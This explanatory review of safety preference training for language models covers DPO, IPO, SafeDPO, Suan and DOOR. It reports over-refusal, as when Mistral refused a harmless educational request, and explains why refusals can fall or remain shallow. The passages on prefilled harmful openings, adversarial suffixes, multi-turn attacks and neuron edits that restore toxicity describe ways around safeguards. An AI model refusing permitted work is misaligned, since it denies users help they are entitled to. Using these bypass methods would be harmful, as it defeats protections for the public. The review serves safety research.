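| IPO | 25.4% | 26.3% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.2% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
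| Suan | 13.8% | 11.6% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO gave the fewest harmful answers, but they refused far more harmless prompts and wrote worse answers. On OR-Bench, DPO raised Mistral's refusal rate from 1.8% to 45.4%, but Gemma-2's only from 2.0% to 11.1%. One of the prompts asked for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. Mistral refused after DPO, claiming that this was illegal, and after SafeDPO it replied that making one was impossible.

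IPO caused few extra refusals but improved safety only slightly on most models. On SORRY-Bench, it reduced harmful answers from 39.1% to 35.5% for Falcon-3, but from 40.8% to 10.4% for Llama-3.1. In Alami and colleagues' earlier experiment on a different Falcon model, IPO had the highest safety score on plain requests, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the model and setting.

Suan had the best average quality and refused about as few harmless prompts as IPO, but it gave about twice as many harmful answers as DPO and three times as many as SafeDPO. The abstract's claim of "superior safety alignment" is true only if safety alignment means the overall balance.

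Cherednichenko and Klypa's comparison may also favour Suan, their own method. They chose Suan's τ based on results on Malicious Instruct, XSTest and AlpacaEval, three of the tests in the final comparison, but used default settings for the other methods. When they varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, Suan still did better on quality and over-refusal at every value.

The SafeDPO model's poor writing may come partly from how it was trained. Training updated a small set of added parameters, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 200 times the one Kim and colleagues used. Training of this kind usually needs a higher rate, but such a large difference makes it hard to attribute the low quality score to SafeDPO itself.

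The preference pairs could also explain some of DPO's over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa built DPO's pairs from the safety flags, apparently with a safe answer always preferred to an unsafe one. In such pairs, a refusal is never the rejected answer. SafeDPO keeps pairs of two safe answers, in which a useful answer can be preferred to a needless refusal, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than DPO on seven of the eight models.

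Developers can address unnecessary refusals more directly by training the model on harmless prompts and rewarding it for answering them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses two scores for this, one from a reward model for helpfulness and one from a language model that checks for refusals. The refusal scale runs from a direct answer to a refusal that also rejects safe, related requests or scolds the user.

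### What a wrong refusal costs

A model can have a low attack success rate because its answers are useless. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at a β of 0.01, the quality of its answers collapsed, and they concluded that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety.

Over-refusal is also easy to miss if a developer tests only ordinary questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences against adversarial prompts. Both refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but they raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

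People whose harmless requests are refused often have a good reason to mention something dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process and only needs to stop a program. Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

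Refusing more harmless prompts doesn't necessarily make a model safer either. Across the 21 models in that audit, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a developer who strengthens the safety training of a single model may still face a trade-off, as the results for DPO and Suan suggest.

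Whether preventing more harmful answers justifies the extra refusals depends on who uses the model. If a service received 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that look harmful, and the average HarmBench and OR-Bench rates applied, a model trained with DPO would give 48 harmful answers and wrongly refuse 3,170 harmless requests. One trained with Suan would give 116 harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 400 harmless requests. Choosing DPO would therefore prevent 68 harmful answers, with roughly 40 more wrong refusals for each one prevented. That might be justified if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, and unjustified if they were clumsy insults, but an attack success rate counts both kinds of answer equally.

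## Can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

Under some conditions, training a model to refuse makes it refuse less. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In most of their preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to the other made both less likely and harmful answers more likely.

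### How the loss can improve while refusals fall

Suppose a model refuses to write the fraudulent bank letter in one of two ways, A or B, and otherwise writes it. A labeller prefers refusal A because it is more polite. DPO with β at 0.1 could then change the model like this:

| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.23 |
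| Writes the letter | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.12 |

Refusal A was 1.7 times as likely as refusal B and is now ten times as likely, so the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.61. But the model now refuses 33% of the time instead of 80%. The DPO loss depends only on A and B, so it doesn't penalise the letter becoming more than three times as likely. The letter ends with the highest implicit reward, although no labeller compared it with anything.

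Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a third polite refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had noticed that chosen answers often become less likely during DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same on test data, where the average log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Some researchers blamed this on models that were too small, interference between many training examples, or the SFT stage.

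### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on one prompt at a time, with answers of one token each. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After brief SFT on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of answers. The table gives the average probability of the chosen answer before and after its largest fall.

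| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None reported |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None reported |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None reported |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

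When the models learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability moved mainly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". But when the two answers meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability often moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

The chosen answer also became less likely in models that skipped SFT, but of these, only Gemma-2B moved towards answers with a different meaning. Replacing DPO with IPO didn't prevent the problem either. With IPO, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes" and "Sure" became more likely.

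### Why the opposite answer gains

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called an unembedding, W. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the matching numbers in h and that token's W, then adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, which may include most of their negative meaning. Any other token that lies in the remaining direction also becomes more likely.

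An invented example with two numbers per token illustrates this. Let W be (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 2) for "Yes". The first number represents negation, and the second might represent how common the word is as a short reply. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 2), so training raises only the second number in h:

| h | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 72% | 26% | 2% |
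| (1, 2.5) | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| (1, 4.5) | 38% | under 0.01% | 62% |

"No" gains probability at first but then loses it to "Yes", whose second number is larger. Meanwhile, the ratio of "No" to "Never" keeps rising, and the loss keeps falling.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general version that also allows the unembeddings to change during training. For one-token answers, the chosen answer's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

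⟨W(chosen), W(rejected)⟩ + Σ p(z) × ⟨W(z), W(chosen) − W(rejected)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other tokens z, and p(z) is the probability of z. The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens that are already likely lie in the direction of training.

In real models, this direction can be almost at right angles to the unembedding of the chosen answer. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the unembedding of "No" had a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14.

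Ren and Sutherland had proposed another explanation, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a rejected answer shifts that probability mainly to answers that are already likely. They studied a simplified model in which h stays fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer can never become less likely in that model, because the upward push on it is always strong enough to offset the squeezing effect. The squeezing effect therefore can't be the full explanation, and changes in h must be part of it.

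### A score for risky pairs

Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every token. Writing H(y) for the sum of the embeddings along an answer y, Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

CHES = ⟨H(chosen), H(rejected)⟩ − ‖H(chosen)‖².

The second term is the similarity of the chosen answer to itself. The score is therefore high when the network represents the two answers similarly. Suppose H is (3, 1) for one refusal, (3, 2) for another and (−2, 2) for a fraudulent letter. If the first refusal is chosen over the second, the pair has a score of 1. If it is chosen over the letter, the score is −14. The theory therefore predicts more displacement from the pair of refusals.

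The derivation treats the embeddings as numbers that training can adjust directly. It also replaces a large set of coefficients with 1, although only about 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets examined. Because of these simplifications, the score needed an experimental test.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general preference datasets, by CHES score. They trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always caused more displacement. The highest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers much less likely, while the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the amount of displacement.

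The score also tends to rise with the length of the rejected answer, because nearly all embeddings in these models are positively related to each other. To remove this effect in their safety experiment, the researchers replaced the formula's sums with averages.

### When both answers are refusals

That experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model picked the preferred answer.

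For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. One pass of DPO with β at 0.1 had these effects on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one case, Llama had twice refused, in almost the same words, to write an email drawing retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

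Bad choices by the reward model don't explain the fall, because picking the winner at random in tied pairs gave similar results. A trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain it either, because the training aimed only to produce refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. The second result gives developers another reason to drop pairs of two harmful answers, as SafeDPO does, but SafeDPO keeps pairs of two refusals.

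The size of the fall may partly reflect the choice of learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the largest at which the loss still decreased. A lower rate would probably have changed the models less.

### What stopped refusals from falling

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a harmful answer. The second was to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely. The third was to replace the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled ones, which came from many different models, and to always pair a refusal with a harmful answer.

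All three prevented the fall. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers alongside the effect on refusals:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

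In the last row, surprisingly, the chosen answers became much less likely even as the models refused more. This is possible because the figures measure the likelihood of particular refusals, word for word, and a model can become more likely to refuse in other words. Likelihood displacement is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model has become less safe.

Filtering worked better than the SFT term, even though the researchers had tuned that term to produce as many refusals as possible on the training prompts. However, the filter kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again above that, so a developer using this method would have to discard at least 85% of the data. The test on the human-labelled pairs was milder than the others because its learning rate was only a fifth as high.

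Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. They propose using ordinary DPO for pairs with a clear difference and a more cautious method for the rest. That method makes many small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into a single update. In their experiments it improved chat quality, and the probabilities of individual pairs changed in ways consistent with less displacement. These results don't establish that it would have prevented the fall in refusals.

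Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and other safety-training results suggest that it doesn't. DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF made Falcon and LLaMA-7B far safer. The preference pairs used to train them came from an existing dataset and probably contained fewer near-identical refusals. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 had learned to refuse before DPO, which put them closer to the conditions in which displacement is dangerous, so it may have contributed to their loss of safety.

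*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also reports a fall in refusals, after DPO on ordinary chat preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. In two versions of a model, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points lower than after SFT. But those votes probably favour compliance anyway, so the fall isn't clear evidence of displacement.

### Different in content or in style?

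Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with clearly different answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that one easy way to get such pairs works badly for safety. This method takes the chosen answers from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the model in training.

Wang and colleagues used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the safety comparison, they kept the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and varied the source of the answers. The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst. Drawing answers from a pool of many models was less effective. The worst approaches took the chosen answer from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the original dataset, and paired it with one of the model's own answers. When the pairs were instead built from 10,000 general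 prompts in UltraFeedback, all these approaches did about equally well on tests of general ability.

When GPT-4o's answers were used as the chosen ones, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. Li and colleagues had a related problem with Index-1.9B, which was harmed by training on refusals written by people but not on its own.

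The two findings are compatible if the answers in a pair should differ in whether they help with the harm but be similar in style. The lowest-scoring pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment met both conditions, because one model wrote both answers and usually only one was a refusal. Their human-labelled pairs avoided the shortcut in another way, because refusals and harmful answers both came from many models, so an answer's style was a poor guide to whether it was chosen.

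The studies' results still conflict somewhat, because Wang and colleagues' best method resembles the one that made Llama refuse less. In both, the model wrote its own answers and a reward model ranked them. However, Wang and colleagues picked the best and worst of several answers, which should produce fewer near-ties than comparing only two. They also used about 27 times as many prompts. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

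A smaller result also supports selecting training data carefully. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did better after DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs with contrasting answers than after DPO on the larger original dataset.

### A push that fades too early

Even training on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer may not teach a model to refuse reliably. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, attribute this to the weight in the DPO gradient, which shrinks as the gap between the refusal's implicit reward and the harmful answer's widens. The gap can widen because the refusal becomes more likely or because the harmful answer becomes less likely, and DPO treats both cases the same.

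Suppose the reference model refuses to write the bank letter 1% of the time and writes one particular convincing version 90% of the time. Training then cuts that version to 0.01% but raises refusals only to 2%, and slightly different letters make up the rest. The odds of a refusal relative to the original letter have risen 18,000-fold. With β at 0.5, the setting Zhao and colleagues used, the weight DPO gives this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so training on it has almost stopped even though the model still hardly ever refuses.

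With β at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.27, so part of this weakness depends on the choice of β. When Cherednichenko and Klypa introduced Suan, they made the opposite complaint, that DPO keeps training a model to refuse after it has learned to. Both complaints can be correct because the weight depends on how much the odds have changed, not on the current refusal rate, so DPO can stop too early on one request and too late on another.

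Zhao and colleagues also point out that DPO doesn't directly penalise answers outside its preference pairs. If an update that favours the refusal also makes one of those answers more likely, the refusal can lose probability to it, as "No" did to "Yes".

### Training the refusal directly

Their alternative, Dual-Objective Optimisation for Refusal (DOOR), trains on the two answers separately. Leaving aside one addition to the prompts, its loss is

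−log p(refusal) − (2/β) log σ(−s(harmful)),

where s is the implicit reward. The first term is ordinary SFT on the refusal. The second, called negative preference optimisation, makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model.

At the start of training, DOOR gives equal weight to making the refusal more likely and making the harmful answer less likely. The weight on the harmful answer shrinks as that answer becomes rare, but the weight on the refusal stays the same. In the bank letter example, DOOR would keep training the model to refuse when DPO had nearly stopped. DOOR's updates become small only when the refusal is already close to certain.

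Some of the prompts include the opening of a harmful answer, so the model also learns to stop partway through one and refuse. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the reference model. The researchers also mixed in ordinary training on harmless instructions to protect the models' general abilities.

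They tested the methods with adversarial prompts on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In the "opening" test, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer. In the "added text" test, the attacker adds text that a program has optimised to weaken refusals. In the "several turns" test, the attacker builds up to the harmful request gradually. The table gives attack success rates. All the trained models had been taught to refuse after a harmful opening.

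| Training | Llama, opening | Llama, added text | Llama, several turns | Gemma, opening | Gemma, added text | Gemma, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% |

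DOOR clearly beat DPO in the first two tests on both models. Much of its advantage in the first test seems to come from the SFT term, because SFT alone did almost as well. In the multi-turn test, DOOR helped little and did worse than DPO on Gemma.

DPO also made the refusals in the training data less likely after a harmful opening than they had been in the original model, which is another case of likelihood displacement. As with the filtered pairs, the model still became safer, as DPO reduced Llama's attack success rate in that test from 54.7% to 21.0%.

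Zhao and colleagues report refusal rates of about 40% on XSTest, even for the original models. These figures probably include the benchmark's unsafe prompts, so they are a poor guide to over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) independently tested W-DOOR on Gemma-2-2B and found that it raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 9%. W-DOOR was also less robust than the study's own defence. *TRACE* (2026) compares W-DOOR with its own method, but some of its W-DOOR runs left out the token weights and the training on harmless instructions, so those runs don't test the full W-DOOR method.

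## Does preference training remove harmful abilities or only suppress them?

Preference training mostly suppresses harmful abilities. After DPO, a model still contains the components that produced toxic text before training, and chat models that refuse a harmful request will often finish the answer if someone supplies its first few words. Research so far doesn't show that preference training erases what a model knows about committing crimes. How much it suppresses that knowledge depends on the training. In one 2026 experiment, a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as the standard version.

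### Telling the possibilities apart

Suppose a model would write a fraudulent bank letter before preference training but refuses afterwards. It may have lost the knowledge it needs, such as how banks address their customers. It may still have that knowledge but rarely use it for fraud. Or training may have changed only the start of the answer, so that the model would write the rest of the letter if its answer began with "Dear customer".

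One way to test whether preference training removed a model's ability to write a fraudulent letter is to intervene without giving it any new information about fraud. No such intervention will bring the letter back if the knowledge is gone, so if a small change inside the network does, the knowledge was still there. If supplying the first few words is enough to bring it back, and the model gives the later words about the same probabilities as before training, then training changed little except the opening. Retraining the model on fraudulent letters is a less clear test, because the model could relearn the skill from them.

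DPO's loss does not favour a thorough change over a shallow one. It depends only on the probability of a whole letter, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose training makes a 200-token letter 9,000 times less likely. It could do this by cutting the probability of the first token from 0.9 to 0.0001, or by making every token about 4.5% less likely. The letter's implicit reward is the same either way. But if only the first token's probability has changed, a model that produces that token is as likely as before to write the rest.

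### What DPO changes inside a network

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of how DPO reduces toxic text. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron compares the network's current representation of the text with a fixed pattern. The better the match, the more strongly the neuron activates and adds its own fixed list of numbers to the representation. Some of these lists make swear words and insults more likely.

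To find the neurons responsible for toxic output, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal representations. It was right 94% of the time. They then looked for neurons whose output pointed in the direction the classifier associated with toxicity.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 training pairs for DPO from Wikipedia sentences, each pairing a preferred ordinary continuation with a rejected toxic one. After training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet its parameters barely changed, including those of the neurons that promote toxic text. These neurons activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up and moved the model's internal representation away from the patterns that trigger them. They therefore describe the ability to produce toxic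 text as "bypassed" rather than removed.

They confirmed this by making seven of the 98,304 neurons easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original level, with no loss of fluency. This edit may have overridden DPO's changes without reversing them, but it included no examples of toxic language, so the network must have kept the ability to produce it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They measured this with activation patching. They trained a copy of each model with DPO and recorded how strongly its neurons activated on average. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to the recorded values and measured the toxicity of what it wrote. If those neurons explained all of DPO's effect, the patched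 model would have been about as non-toxic as the trained one.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Original with toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. DPO weakened some neurons that push towards toxicity and strengthened others that push away from it. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in these helpful ways, and most of the others shifted slightly the wrong way. When the researchers copied all the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell more than it had under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is unsurprising, because they had picked neurons that DPO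 had already shifted away from toxicity.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is more convincing because it used nothing from the DPO-trained models. They changed the activations of about 55% of the original model's neurons by 1%, each in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, with some loss of text quality.

They conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. But their experiments show how toxicity falls and don't test how easily it returns. A change spread over 100,000 neurons might even be harder to undo than one confined to a few.

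Toxic wording is also quite different from help with a crime. The classifiers in both studies mainly identified swear words, whereas writing a fraudulent bank letter takes mostly the same skills as writing a genuine one. Training is therefore unlikely to remove the ability completely, because the model could then no longer help a bank's staff write genuine letters. But these experiments don't show where a network stores its knowledge of fraud, or whether DPO affects that knowledge the way it affects swearing.

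### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the opening of an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat versions were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the results don't isolate the effect of preference training.

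Both chat models nearly always began with a stock refusal. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin with a refusal.

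Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a set of instructions into the chat model and the base model, one token at a time, and used the KL divergence to compare the two models' probabilities for each next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, when the chat model's predictions were close to those of the base model.

Llama's chat model gave almost no harmful answers when it began the answers itself. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% when it was given the first 40.

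They suggest that the usual training data can't correct this. In SFT, people don't write answers that start to explain a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

DPO trains on whole harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair, but it may still mainly change how the model begins its answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, both SFT and DPO mostly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave those for later tokens close to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF has the same problem, because early tokens affect everything after them and so receive stronger training signals. DPO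 could make this worse because it applies one weight to the whole pair. If a change to the opening has already produced a wide gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, training on the later tokens weakens too.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing kind of training example, in which the model starts a harmful answer and then refuses. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to refuse from there. Training on ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original answers, helped preserve its other abilities.

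This SFT reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% after 5 tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. The model's win rate on a test of chat quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The later DOOR method uses similar examples.

### When a harmful answer is already under way

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer harmful openings, up to thousands of tokens. On one set of requests, several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, went from refusing nearly everything to refusing less than 10% of the time after a 25-token opening. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from May 2025, kept refusing after longer openings than the open models did, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

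Training on harmful answers that break off into refusals helped only partly. When an answer already contained 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary chat version. Qi and colleagues' training examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, so the refusals may not extend far beyond the lengths used in training.

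These figures may overstate the danger. The researchers looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens, so a model that switched to harmless text without refusing would count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models could still refuse. Chat models use a special marker to show where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training repeatedly places refusals straight after it. When the researchers inserted this marker partway through a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens, and Gemma's rose to between 79% and 94%. The models had both the harmful ability and the ability to refuse, and the position in the conversation largely determined which one appeared.

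They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the inserted marker. In validation tests on several families of models, it distinguished harmful from harmless conversations more than 99.5% of the time. The researchers see this as evidence of an "innate" sense of harmfulness. But a classifier can detect information that a model doesn't use, and that information may not come from safety training. GPT-2's internal states, for example, already distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments before DPO. The returning refusals are better evidence that models can still use something from safety training later in an answer.

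### Making DPO reach further

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) kept the DPO loss but changed the order of the training pairs. Its method, Staged-Competence, counts a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, with harder pairs introduced gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. This resets the implicit rewards to zero, so every pair starts the next stage with a weight of 0.5.

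The preference data first needed cleaning. A judge model rated 82% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because the labels mark only the *safer* of two answers. In Anthropic's comparisons, the judge rated 87% of the rejected answers safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which the refusals had already been stripped. To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe answers from the test data and calculated, for each token up to position 128,

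suppression = log p(token before training) − log p(token after training).

In total, Staged-Competence reduced the log-probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 per token with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. If these are natural logarithms, standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and Staged-Competence made it about 8,000 times less likely.

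Standard DPO therefore had a considerable effect beyond the opening in this experiment, which complicates the idea that it is always shallow. Even so, the models often produced harmful answers after a harmful opening of 20 tokens:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals stripped) | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Staged-Competence | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

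These rates may be somewhat too high because the judge read the supplied opening as part of the answer. But the suppression scores could also make the model look safer than it is, since they cover only particular unsafe texts and the model could explain the same crime in other words.

On plain requests from three unfamiliar test sets, the average rate of harmful answers was 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with the staged version. For fraud and deception, the rates were 36.2% and 4.5%, although only 2.5% of the training prompts were about fraud. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1 to 3 points. The results still depended heavily on the training data. With a larger and noisier set of preference pairs, Llama gave harmful answers 72% of the time after standard DPO and 66% after staged training.

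Other methods also change the model's predictions beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and the trained model's probabilities differ from the base model's throughout its answers to harmful prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment before deciding whether to help. Most of the change occurs in that assessment, and after the decision the model's predictions return to what they were before this training. Safety training therefore need not affect only the first few tokens, but neither result shows that the model has lost any harmful knowledge.

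### How strong is the case for suppression?

The theory behind DPO also predicts suppression, because the optimal model only rescales the reference model's probabilities. If every convincing fraudulent letter has the same low reward, training makes them all rarer by the same factor. When the optimal model does write one, the letter is as good as before. So even perfect DPO or RLHF training would not remove the ability.

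However, the formula doesn't imply that training will be shallow. Suppose the reference model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off the letter after "Dear customer" and refusing. If the reward for doing so is 2 higher than for finishing the letter, and β is 0.1, the ideal model would break off almost every time. Real models often don't, probably because their training data rarely include answers that start to comply and then refuse.

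The models that Kumar and colleagues retrained are further evidence that knowledge about crime can survive safety training. The models' refusals had been removed, and before retraining they gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the test requests, while the original releases refused almost all of them. This conclusion assumes that the people who removed the refusals did not also teach the models about crime.

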